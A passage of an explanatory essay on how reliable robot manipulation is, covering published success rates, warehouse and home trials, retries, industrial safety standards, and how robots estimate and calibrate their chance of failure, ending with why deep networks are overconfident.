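A company can film several runs and publish the longest, so the first four rows are weak evidence of anything better than 99%. The run of 1,800 blocks is stronger evidence, because a robot with a 99% success rate could not plausibly produce one that long, even if the company chose the best of many runs. The true rate on that task is probably 99.9% or higher. This estimate applies to one kind of block in one setup, and a run without intervention can still include blocks that the robot dropped and picked up again. The company says that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that some would need more than 99% to be useful.

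Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, tested longer jobs against written criteria in *π∗0.6* (2025), a paper named after its model. People judged each run:

| Task | What counted as success | Time limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt or shorts | Taken from a basket, folded and stacked | 200 seconds | Over 90% |
| Button-up shirt | Folded correctly and stacked | 500 seconds | Below 90% |
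| Double espresso | Every step done, with no serious mistake such as a spill | 200 seconds | Over 90% |
| Cardboard box | Folded from a flat sheet, labelled and stacked | 600 seconds | About 90% each for folding and labelling |

Most of the box failures happened because the robot ran out of time, which costs money but doesn't injure anyone. These results came from versions of the model trained separately for each job. According to The Decoder, the company's later π0.7 is a single model that does as well as those versions on laundry, espresso and boxes. It also folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on an industrial robot for which the company had no folding data.

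### Shifts in warehouses, laundries and shops

Companies that put robots to work usually report autonomy, the share of the work done without human help. In an account published by Physical Intelligence (2026), the robot maker Ultra describes a robot packing customer orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with a remote team stepping in when it got stuck. If this is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that the robot packed 165 items an hour and that a laundry-folding robot at a San Francisco cleaner's reached 92% autonomy.

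How often a robot works without human help doesn't show how often it succeeds. A robot can put the wrong item in a box without anyone stepping in, and a remote worker can fix an order that the robot would have gotten wrong. Ultra says its human team ensures that orders are correct, so the customer gets the combined reliability of the robot and the team.

The longest continuous run was a livestream by Figure, the company behind the BMW deployment, in which humanoid robots took turns sorting packages. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* described nearly 40 hours and 50,000 packages with no reported failures. A week after the livestream began, Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) reported about 249,560 packages, or one every three seconds. The run shows endurance but does not establish accuracy, because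 with a 1% error rate the robots would have mishandled about 2,500 packages without the line stopping. Outside experts noticed pauses and occasional errors and called the task narrow, according to a summary of Business Insider's coverage by goargulaainews (2026).

*Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) describes a November trial in a less orderly setting, a Shanghai convenience store, where the Chinese company AGIBOT had six humanoids work a 24-hour shift. The robots handled 1,730 tasks. Four finished the shift, one failed at stocking shelves, and one left the shop after it could not get around a full rubbish bin, so the success rate per robot shift was 67%. The same week, two Xiaomi humanoids sorted parts in a factory for eight hours with no reported malfunctions, but Xiaomi would not say how many parts they had sorted.

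### Harder tasks and unfamiliar homes

Much of the recent progress comes from general language models that control robots by writing code. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks results across many benchmarks for the company's public leaderboard. By November 2026, the leading policy could finish 43% of the tasks on five of these benchmarks in at least four out of five tries. Three months earlier the share was 25%, and a year before that it was 17%.

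The hardest tasks are still mostly unsolved. In the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, which uses real robots, the top language model fully completes one in ten of them, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. Playground calculates that the completion rate would reach about 90% within a year if the pace since September continued, which is still short of 99%. At the average pace of the past two years, it would reach about 25% in that time.

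Figure's test of its Helix 2.5 model is one of the most informative tests of robot manipulation, because the company published the number of trials and used a strict criterion for success. In September 2026, its humanoids tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels in 30 homes around San Francisco. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The robots had practised all three chores elsewhere, but the homes and the objects were new to them. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole chore without any safety intervention by a person, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻.

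The low score is partly due to the all-or-nothing rule, which counted a room as tidy only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys. A robot with an independent 96% chance of putting away each toy would clear a room of 14 toys only 56% of the time. The strict score is fairer for someone buying a robot, because even one missed toy leaves the room untidy, but the success rate per toy is more useful to an engineer.

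As a control, Figure also tested a model with the same design and the same training on the three chores, but without pretraining on recordings of human behaviour. It succeeded in 9% of trials, as Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Broad pretraining therefore greatly improved how well the skills carried over to new places.

### When the lighting or the wording changes

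In a simulator, testers can change the scene and keep everything else the same. RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, has a randomised mode that varies the clutter, lighting, background, table height and wording of the instruction. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a small, fast vision-language-action model and reports 100 runs per task in each mode. The model's average success rate was 88.0% in the ordinary scenes and 88.1% in the randomised ones, so the changes did not measurably lower it.

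Training on varied scenes is a likely reason for this good result, but kinds of variation missing from the training data can still ruin a policy's performance. For example, the shirt-folding robot that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested failed every time after people reorganised the laboratory.

High success rates in simulation do not carry over directly to real robots. *TurboVLA* succeeded in 1,952 of 2,000 runs (97.6%) on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. *VITA-VLA* (2025) reports a similar 97.3% on LIBERO for another model, but 82.0% over 200 trials on a real two-armed robot. The real tasks were different, so the 15-point gap does not only reflect what the simulator leaves out.

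The wording of instructions can affect reliability more than any other factor in this section. According to BusinessGhana, a Physical Intelligence researcher said that a robot in an early air fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time, then 95% after she spent half an hour improving how the team explained the task to the model. This is an anecdote, not a controlled test, but if it is roughly right, a customer who words a request badly could see the robot fail far more often than it did in the demonstration.

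### Why contact is difficult

Unlike a driverless car, which should avoid touching anything, a robot arm has to touch things to do its job, and small errors matter much more during contact. If a robot is putting a 10-millimetre tube into a 10.5-millimetre hole, the tube can be off-centre by at most a quarter of a millimetre. When the tip of the tube is 30 centimetres from the robot's wrist, an error of a tenth of a degree in the estimated wrist angle puts the tip off by half a millimetre, twice that limit.

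Grip depends on things that a camera can't see. A gripper with two flat fingers holds an object without slipping only if

2 × friction coefficient × squeezing force ≥ weight

A half-kilogram bottle weighs about 4.9 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the fingers must squeeze with at least 4.9 newtons. If condensation lowers the coefficient to 0.2, they need about 12 newtons. A robot that has learned to squeeze with 8 newtons will hold the dry bottle and drop the wet one, although the two may look the same. Squeezing harder every time would crush paper cups. Robots in Chinese garment factories have the same trouble separating two layers of fabric, because too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it (People's Daily Online, *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*, 2026).

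Cloth is also hard to manipulate because it has no fixed shape. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid part, but a crumpled shirt can lie in endlessly many ways, with its collar or a sleeve hidden underneath. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) lists problems that the company's customers ran into, including an inside-out garment, an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop and a part that landed in the wrong position.

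Mistakes like these are more serious because robots don't reliably recover from them. A policy trained on demonstrations learns mainly from people who do the job well, so its training data contains few examples of a half-dropped cup or a shirt with one sleeve folded under. A small slip puts the robot in a situation it has little training for, where it is more likely to make another mistake that takes it even further from the situations it was trained on.

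Suppose a job has 100 steps and the robot has a 1% chance at each step of slipping into an unfamiliar situation. A robot that recovers at once takes one bad step per job on average, while one that never recovers takes about 37, because every step after the slip is also bad. The chance of a first slip is the same in both cases. For long jobs, teaching a robot to recover can therefore help more than making it more precise.

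### Learning from practice

One way to supply the missing examples is to let the robot make its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards success and adjusts the policy so that it succeeds more often. The method in *π∗0.6* has four steps:

1. The policy learns the task from human demonstrations.
2. The robot attempts the task many times. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
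3. A second network learns to predict, from any moment in an attempt, how many steps remain until success. If the robot fumbles the cup, the predicted number jumps.
4. The policy trains again on all the attempts, good and bad, with each action marked according to whether it improved the prospects by enough. In use, the robot asks its policy only for actions of the good kind.

The marking lets the program learn from failed attempts without copying them. On the hardest tasks, button-up shirts and espresso, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour. It also cut failures roughly in half, which gains about a third of a nine on a logarithmic scale, where each full nine is a tenfold reduction in failures.

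Practice worked especially well against one fault, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The team laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the earlier policy often made this mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot folded the shirt properly 97% of the time. That figure covers only this shirt and starting position.

Other groups report gains from practice on real robots too:

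- In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a team at Shanghai AI Lab raised success on four tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts, and to as much as 100% when people helped during training.
- *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a rise from 43.4% to 75.1% over four tasks. The robot reached 100% on one involving a toy duck, but only 48.9% on pushing a T-shaped block into place.
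- In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), a robot chose its own practice tasks and software judged the results. Average success over eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. In a typical six-hour session of 456 attempts, it ran for at most 48 minutes without an interruption.

The largest of these improvements, from 30% to 90%, cut failures by a factor of seven, and the smallest cut them by less than half. All of them started from high failure rates, which makes practice efficient because the robot has many failures to learn from. At that six-hour session's pace of about 76 attempts an hour, a robot with a 72% success rate fails about 21 times an hour. At 99% it fails about once every 80 minutes, and at 99.9% about once every 13 hours. Somebody also has to put the objects back after many of the attempts. Practice therefore gets slower and more expensive with each additional nine in the success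 rate, unless engineers deliberately start the robot in situations where it tends to fail, as they did with the orange shirt.

### What a second try is worth

Robots that handle objects have a big advantage over cars because they can often try again after a failure. If a robot fails to grasp an object 1% of the time, always notices the failure, and has an independent 1% chance of failing on the second try, then both tries fail in 0.01% of cases. One retry therefore raises the success rate from 99% to 99.99%.

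In practice, neither assumption holds completely. Some failures have a lasting cause, such as a transparent wrapper that the camera can't see, and will recur however often the robot tries. The robot also misses some failures. If p is the failure rate per try, d is the share of failures that the robot notices, and c is the share that are certain to recur, then

failure rate after one retry = p × [(1 − d) + d × (c + (1 − c) × p)]

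| Failures noticed | Failures certain to recur | Failure rate after one retry |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 0.01% |
| 90% | None | 0.11% |
| All | Half | 0.51% |
| 90% | Half | 0.55% |

If half the failures recur on every retry, a 1% failure rate falls only to about 0.5%, even with a perfect failure detector, and a third or tenth try hardly helps. A retry might work better if the robot approached from another side, used its other hand or moved the object first. Generalist reports this kind of behaviour from GEN-1. After a knock shifted a metal washer in its grip, GEN-1 might put the washer down and pick it up again, or pass it to the other hand.

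A simulated test gives a rough idea of how often failures recur. In *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026), a system called RoboDawn succeeded 31.2% of the time when it could issue 60 commands per task, and 47.2% when it could issue 240. The paper attributes the improvement to recovery from failures. Four independent tries of 60 commands each would have produced at least one success 78% of the time, so most of the failures must have had causes that more time did not remove. Some of the gain probably came from tasks that need more than 60 commands, so retries helped even less than the gain suggests.

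Weave, the company that runs the robot at the San Francisco laundry, counts how often the robot misses two or more grasps in a row during a load. According to Physical Intelligence, adding Weave's recordings to the model's pretraining data cut these repeated misses by 42% and human interventions by 50%. These results also suggest that more relevant training data can remove some lasting causes of failure that retries can't.

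### Dropped parcels, dropped patients and struck workers

The retry arithmetic applies only if the first failure does no lasting harm. A robot that drops a parcel can usually pick it up again, and a warehouse can treat a 1% drop rate as an operating cost. But retrying can't undo the harm if a robot hits a worker or drops a patient while lifting them out of bed. For those events, the first-attempt failure rate is what matters, and none of the trials in this section is nearly large enough to show that this rate is acceptably low.

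Improvising makes a robot's retries more useful, but it can also add to the danger. Generalist says its robots reach for falling objects without having been trained to, and warns that such behaviour can be a liability as well as a strength. Lunging for a falling phone is helpful when nobody is nearby, but can be dangerous if a person is reaching for it too.

Factories deal with this through ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025. The standard sets no minimum success rate for the task. Instead, the installer must assess and reduce the risks of the whole application, including the tool and the object it carries. The traditional safeguard is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when somebody opens it. If people must share the space with a moving robot, the installer has two main options.

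One is to keep the robot away from people. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot must slow down or stop before the two can touch. In simplified form,

minimum distance = walking speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + distance the robot travels before it stops + safety margin

A person is usually assumed to walk at 1.6 metres a second, so a robot that takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop needs 0.8 metres of clearance for the person's movement alone.

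The other option is to allow contact but limit its force and pressure, with different limits for different parts of the body. The 2025 revision took this approach from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, which allows up to 140 newtons on the chest and 65 on the face when the robot presses on someone. The installer has to measure the forces to check them. A light, slow arm with rounded edges may pass, but the same arm holding a knife probably won't, because even a small force on a blade can cut.

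The functions that stop or limit the robot have to be far more reliable than the policy. By default, the 2011 edition of the standard required less than one dangerous failure per million hours, which corresponds to level 2 on the hourly scale of IEC 61508. The 2025 edition sets requirements for individual functions. An arm whose policy fails on 1% of picks can therefore meet the standard if a separate, much more reliable system prevents those failures from hurting anyone.

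Keeping robots away from people, limiting their force and stopping them work less well as safeguards outside factories. ISO 10218 does not cover home or personal care robots, which have their own standard, ISO 13482. A robot that lifts patients has to touch them and press hard enough to carry their weight. Stopping is not always safe either, because it may leave the patient suspended.

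## What a useful uncertainty estimate has to tell a robot

A robot can avoid some failures by stopping or asking a person for help before it acts. But a robot that stops too often gets little done. It therefore needs an estimate of how likely it is to fail that is good enough for deciding whether to act, stop or ask for help.

### When to act and when to ask

In the simplest case, the robot should go ahead if

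chance of failure × cost of failure < cost of stopping or asking

The highest acceptable chance of failure is therefore the cost of asking divided by the cost of a failure. Suppose that asking takes up a dollar's worth of a worker's time, and that the worker then always does the job safely:

| Job | Cost of a failure | Ask if the chance of failure is above |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a parcel | $5 | 20% |
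| Moving a vase | $100 | 1% |
| Handing someone a sharp tool | $1 million | 1 in a million |

Small errors in the estimate matter far more for the tool than for the parcel. Suppose the robot estimates its chance of injuring someone with the tool at 1 in 10 million. The expected cost is ten cents, so it goes ahead without asking. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is $100, a hundred times the cost of asking. The estimate was off by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, an error that would change the parcel's expected cost by a twentieth of a cent.

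Every threshold implies a price for an injury, even though setting one is uncomfortable. If a robot accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury to save a dollar, its threshold implies that the injury costs no more than $10,000.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers should start from the decision and its costs when they choose a measure of uncertainty. It measures uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action, so the same chance of failure can mean different amounts of uncertainty in different jobs. With a 1% chance of failure, the expected loss is five cents for the parcel, where the robot's best action is to move it, and a dollar for the tool, where its best action is to ask.

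### Calibration

The threshold rule works only if the robot's estimates match how often it really fails. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define a perfectly calibrated robot as one for which

P(success | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1

If such a robot gives many attempts a confidence score of 80%, it succeeds in 80% of them.

The usual measure of how far a robot falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort attempts into bins by confidence score, compare the average score in each bin with the success rate, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the attempts:

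ECE = sum over bins of (attempts in bin / all attempts) × |success rate − average confidence|

Here is a made-up example with 1,000 attempts:

| Average confidence | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 582 | 97% | 2 points | 1.2 |
| 90% | 300 | 255 | 85% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 60% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 10 points | 1.0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 3.7 percentage points. The top row contributes only a third of it but may well be the most dangerous. The scores in that row imply 6 failures in 600 attempts (1%), but the robot fails 18 times (3%). If a failure cost $50 and asking for help cost $1, the robot should ask whenever the chance of failure is above 2%. Relying on these scores, it would go ahead with all 600 attempts when it should have asked.

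The ECE itself is also hard to measure. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) warns that estimates based on bins can miss miscalibration. For example, suppose half the attempts in a bin are scored 95%, half are scored 85%, and both halves succeed 90% of the time. The overconfidence in the first half cancels the underconfidence in the second, so the bin shows no gap.

Small samples can make a well-calibrated robot look miscalibrated. Zollo and Zemel ran 500 simulated attempts for each set of tasks and split them into 12 bins of about 42. With bins that small, a perfectly calibrated robot with a 90% success rate would show an average gap of nearly four percentage points between its predicted and observed success rates by chance alone, unless the testers corrected for it.

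### A calibrated robot that never gives a warning

A robot that gives every attempt 99% confidence and succeeds 99% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Its scores are useless as warnings, because failed attempts get the same score as successful ones. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* about any predictor that always gives the average success rate.

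*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of predicting whether a simulated robot would succeed. The method with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) gave every run the same score, so it was no better than chance at telling failures from successes.

A useful estimate must also separate attempts that are likely to succeed from those that are likely to fail, which researchers call discrimination. Suppose two robots each make 10,000 attempts and fail in 100. The first gives every attempt a 99% chance of success. The second gives 9,900 attempts a chance of about 99.5%, and 50 of them fail. It gives the remaining 100 a 50% chance, and 50 of those fail. Both robots' estimates are calibrated, but a person who takes over the second robot's 100 doubtful attempts can prevent half of its failures.

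The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues split it into two parts. If s is the success rate among attempts with the same confidence score, then

Brier score = average of (confidence − s)² + average of s × (1 − s)

The first part measures miscalibration and is zero for both robots. The second part is small when attempts with the same score nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. It is 0.0099 for the robot that always gives 99% and about 0.0075 for the other.

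### Other requirements

Calibration has to hold within each kind of situation as well as overall. Suppose nine-tenths of the objects an arm handles are boxes, which it never drops, and the rest are glasses, which it drops 10% of the time. An estimate of a 99% chance of success for every object is right on average, but the risk of dropping a glass is ten times what the estimate implies.

Calibration across many such groups at once is called multicalibration. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes a test for it. Engineers train a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. If the second model predicts these errors better than the first model's confidence scores do, those scores have left out available information.

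Distribution shift can make an uncertainty estimate unreliable even if it was accurate in testing. A robot arm might be well calibrated by day, then succeed only 80% of the time at night while its confidence scores stay at 99%. It would then fail 20 times as often as its scores imply, when warnings are most needed. Rabanser and Papernot took image classifiers that could decline to answer and tested them on distorted photographs and on tissue images from a different hospital. As the shift grew, the classifiers got worse at declining the cases they would get wrong.

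A robot shouldn't treat everything unfamiliar as dangerous. A new tablecloth changes every camera image but may not affect the grasp. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, note that unfamiliar input alone does not reliably indicate failure in modern policies.

When harm is severe, the estimate must be accurate at very small probabilities, which are the hardest to check. By the rule of three, testers need about 30,000 successful attempts without a failure, each given a 99.99% chance of success, to show that such attempts fail no more than once in 10,000. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to yes-or-no outcomes. A robot that misses a person by a centimetre gets the same "safe" label as one that misses by a metre.

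Testers can learn more from each run by recording a quantity such as contact force. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) describes a theory for checking separately how often an outcome exceeds a limit and by how much. For a robot arm, this would mean predicting both how often contact force exceeds 200 newtons and how hard those contacts are.

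The choice of score also matters, because the Brier score barely distinguishes a confidence of 99% from one of 99.99% when an attempt fails. It penalises the first by 0.98 and the second by almost exactly 1. The negative log-likelihood, which Zollo and Zemel also report, penalises a failure by −ln(1 − confidence), which is 4.6 for 99% and 9.2 for 99.99%.

The estimate must also arrive while the robot can still act on it. Huang and colleagues tested one method that gives the policy the same instruction in several wordings and takes about 0.7 seconds per estimate. Their own method takes 0.065 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers more than a metre in 0.7 seconds, but about 10 centimetres in 0.065.

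Waiting can be worthwhile if it is safe. In Zollo and Zemel's example, a robot whose gripper is hovering above a wine glass can gather more information before it commits to an action. In their simulations, calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse.

Finally, the estimate has to cover the whole task, because each step can have an estimated 99% chance of success while the robot is still likely to fail somewhere in a long job. A policy's probabilities for its next action may not even measure that step's chance of success. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that a policy that learns to imitate people does not explicitly learn whether its own behaviour will succeed.

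These probabilities can mislead in both directions. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues describe a robot that learned from people who opened and closed an empty gripper at random. The policy has high uncertainty about whether to open or close the gripper, but the choice doesn't affect the task. After a robot has knocked over a bottle and can no longer succeed, its policy may still have high confidence in the next movement.

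### Lack of knowledge and chance

Only the total chance of failure matters in deciding whether the robot should go ahead. If it should not, the reason for the uncertainty helps determine what it should do instead.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of picking up a kitchen tool because nothing like it was in the training data. The robot can look at the tool from another side or ask a person, and its engineers can collect demonstrations with similar tools.

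Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the situation, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. For example, a robot might have a 50% chance of successfully carrying a stack of plates across a ship's deck because the deck rolls unpredictably. More demonstrations won't change how the deck rolls, so the robot should carry the plates one at a time or wait for calmer water.

Some systems already choose a response this way. The system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) acts when it is confident, asks a question when the instruction is ambiguous, and requests a person's help with the movement when its policy can't do the task. It then learns from that help. The robot arm in *ActiveGrasp* (Lei, Jiang and Daniilidis, 2025) moves its camera to the view predicted to most reduce its uncertainty about possible grasps.

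Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks on the same data and measuring how much they disagree, as Römer and colleagues do. In its standard form,

epistemic uncertainty = uncertainty of the averaged prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions

Uncertainty can be measured in bits, with a maximum of 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome. If two networks both give a grasp a 50% chance of success, their average prediction has 1 bit of uncertainty and so does each separate prediction. The epistemic part is the difference, which is zero. If one network gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is again 50%, with 1 bit of uncertainty, but each network is nearly certain, with only 0.08 bits. The epistemic part is then 0.92 bits.

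Researchers don't agree on this definition. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a model that has narrowed the possible explanations down to two, each of which predicts a different outcome with certainty. The model's epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be if measured by how much the explanations disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many are left.

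Networks can also agree because they share a mistake. If they have all learned to treat yellow clothing as a road sign, they will not disagree about a construction worker in yellow. For safety-critical uses, *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) recommends treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty.

*JUCAL* (2026) notes that an additional measurement can sometimes reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if a camera misses the condensation that makes a bottle slippery, a touch sensor could detect it.

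### Quality scores

Many robots already calculate a number that looks like a chance of success, such as a score for the quality of a possible grasp. For *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017), Mahler, Liang and colleagues simulated 6.7 million grasps and used physics to calculate how well each would resist disturbances, allowing for errors in position and friction. They counted a grasp as good if the result was above a set limit and the gripper hit nothing else. They then trained a network to predict from a depth image whether a grasp was good.

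A score of 0.9 from this network therefore means a 90% chance of passing a test in simulation, and the chance of lifting a real object may be quite different. On real household objects, only one of the 69 grasps that the network rated as robust failed, although a true failure rate of almost 7% could plausibly produce that result. In another experiment, *Planning Multi-Fingered Grasps as Probabilistic Inference in a Learned Deep Network* (2018), a network gave its chosen grasps at least a 96% chance of success, but they succeeded 84% of the time, so failures were at least four times as common as predicted.

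Choosing the grasp with the highest estimated success rate makes overconfidence worse. Suppose a robot compares 100 possible grasps that all have a true success rate of 80%, and its estimates of that rate have random errors, typically of five percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 92 or 93%, and the robot will choose that grasp, which still has only an 80% chance of success. Engineers should therefore check calibration on the grasps the robot actually carries out, as Lei and colleagues do.

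A learned value function estimates how much reward a robot will collect from a given moment. If the only reward is 1 for success, the expected reward equals the chance of success. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use this equality to train a success predictor with reinforcement learning methods. The equality doesn't hold under other reward schemes. For example, many programs discount later rewards. With a discount of 1% per step, a guaranteed success 100 steps away has a value of only 0.37. The value also applies only to the policy it was learned for.

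To turn a score into a probability, engineers need attempts by the actual robot with a clear record of success or failure. They can then fit a curve, for example by Platt scaling:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × score + b)))

Here a and b are the two numbers that best fit the recorded outcomes. A modest number of attempts may be enough to fit only two numbers, but those attempts must include failures. Engineers then need to check the result on new attempts, and again whenever the policy or the working conditions change.

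### When most alarms are false

Suppose an alarm goes off before 90% of a robot's failures, and also before 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded. That sounds like a good detector, but how much an alarm means depends on how common failures are. If r is the failure rate, then

share of alarms that are right = 0.9 × r / (0.9 × r + 0.05 × (1 − r))

Over a million attempts, this gives:

| Failure rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
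|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. As the robot improves, the detector has fewer failures to catch but raises about as many false alarms. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1 in 11,000 for half the alarms to be right.

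Researchers often test detectors on data with many failures, which makes alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in use. One of the real-robot datasets that Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used has 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, like the first row of the table.

Forecasters of rare hazards have the same problem. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses evaluation data in which ice began to form in only about 0.9% of cases. It evaluates ranking and calibration separately, and tests the effect of giving icy cases extra weight in training. Such weighting can distort the probabilities. If failures count 100 times as much as successes, a model that fits the weighted data perfectly will predict about a 50% chance of failure when the true chance is 1%.

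For a warehouse arm that makes 600 picks an hour, a 5% false alarm rate means about 30 false alarms an hour. If each takes a worker two minutes to check, the arm needs a full-time attendant.

An alarm that is right only 0.2% of the time can still be worth checking. If a check costs $1, it is worthwhile whenever the failure would cost more than about $560, as an injury certainly would. But a worker who finds nothing wrong hundreds of times in a row may stop looking carefully. The absence of an alarm is also useful, because the chance of failure is then about 1 in 95,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

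### Declining to act

A robot that may decline attempts can lower its failure rate by doing less work. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes this trade-off with the standard terms coverage, the share of cases a system accepts, and risk, its average error on those cases. Under Chow's rule, the classic strategy, a system acts only when its confidence is high enough given how bad an error would be compared with declining.

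In the calibration example above, the robot can decline the attempts with the lowest scores:

| Attempts the robot accepts | Coverage | Risk | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Average scores of 90% and 99% | 90% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Average score of 99% only | 60% | 3.0% | 0% |

The last column assumes a perfect ranking, in which the robot declines every attempt that would fail before any that would succeed. Rabanser and Papernot use this ideal as a benchmark, although no real system can reach it if some failures are due to chance. The robot in the example falls far short of it, avoiding only 30 of its 93 failures by declining 10% of the work.

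Better calibration alone would not change that. Engineers could replace the scores of 99%, 90% and 60% with the measured success rates of 97%, 85% and 70%, which would reduce the ECE on these attempts to zero. But the order of the scores would stay the same, so at any coverage the robot would decline the same attempts and have the same failures. Similarly, Rabanser and Papernot found that a standard rescaling method improved the calibration of image classifiers but barely improved the choice of which cases to decline, while averaging five separately trained networks helped the most.

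Calibration does matter for setting the threshold. If a failure costs $50 and asking for help costs $1, the robot should accept only attempts with less than a 2% chance of failure. It would accept 600 attempts using the original scores but none using the corrected ones, because even the safest group of attempts fails 3% of the time. To get useful work from the robot, engineers would have to find a score that picks out a safer group, improve the policy, or make failures less costly.

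## Why deep networks are often confident when they are wrong

The confidence scores that deep networks give with their answers are often too high, especially in unfamiliar situations. Engineers can easily correct some causes of this overconfidence, but others would affect any system that learns from a limited number of examples.

### Scores that add up to 100%

The last layer of a network that labels images produces one raw output per label, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called softmax turns these outputs into confidence scores:

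confidence in label k = e^(output k) / sum over all labels j of e^(output j)

Suppose a driverless car's network chooses between "person", "pole" and "sign", and its raw outputs for an image are 5, 2 and 1. Softmax converts these to scores of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Like probabilities, the scores are positive and add up to 100%, but softmax would produce such scores from any three numbers. Doubling every output would leave the ranking the same but raise the score for "person" to 99.7%.

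The scores depend only on the differences between the outputs. Outputs of −5, −8 and −9, which might mean that the image looks like none of the three, also give "person" 93.6%. The scores for an image of a kangaroo add up to 100% too, because the network has no other label to give it.

Softmax still has a good reason behind it, because the usual training loss is lowest when the scores match the true frequencies. This loss is −ln(confidence in the right label), averaged over the examples. Suppose that 90% of blurry images of a certain kind show a person and the rest show a pole. If the network gives "person" a score of 80% for all of them, the average loss is 0.36. At 90% it is 0.33, and at 99% it is 0.47. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training would therefore produce perfectly calibrated scores, meaning scores that match how often the labels are right. Minderer, Djolonga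 and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that real networks can fall short of this because they fit their limited training data too closely.

### How training raises confidence

A small network may be unable to distinguish the blurry people from the blurry poles, so it gives them scores near 90%. A large network can memorise details of each training image and get every label right. After that, training can lower the loss only by raising confidence. The loss on an example falls from 0.105 at 90% confidence to 0.010 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%, and it keeps falling as confidence approaches 100%. The memorised details don't help on new blurry images, so the network might be right 90% of the time with scores close to 100%.

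*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, the network's error rate on test photographs fell from 29% to 27%, but its average loss on the same photographs got worse because its probabilities were becoming less accurate.

They then measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for many networks. They also tried a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides all the raw outputs by one number, T, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out examples. With a T of 2, the 93.6% in the example above becomes 73.6%. Some of their results:

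| Network and test images | ECE before correction | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 110 layers, CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| 152 layers, ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| 152 layers, house numbers | 0.4% | 0.2% |

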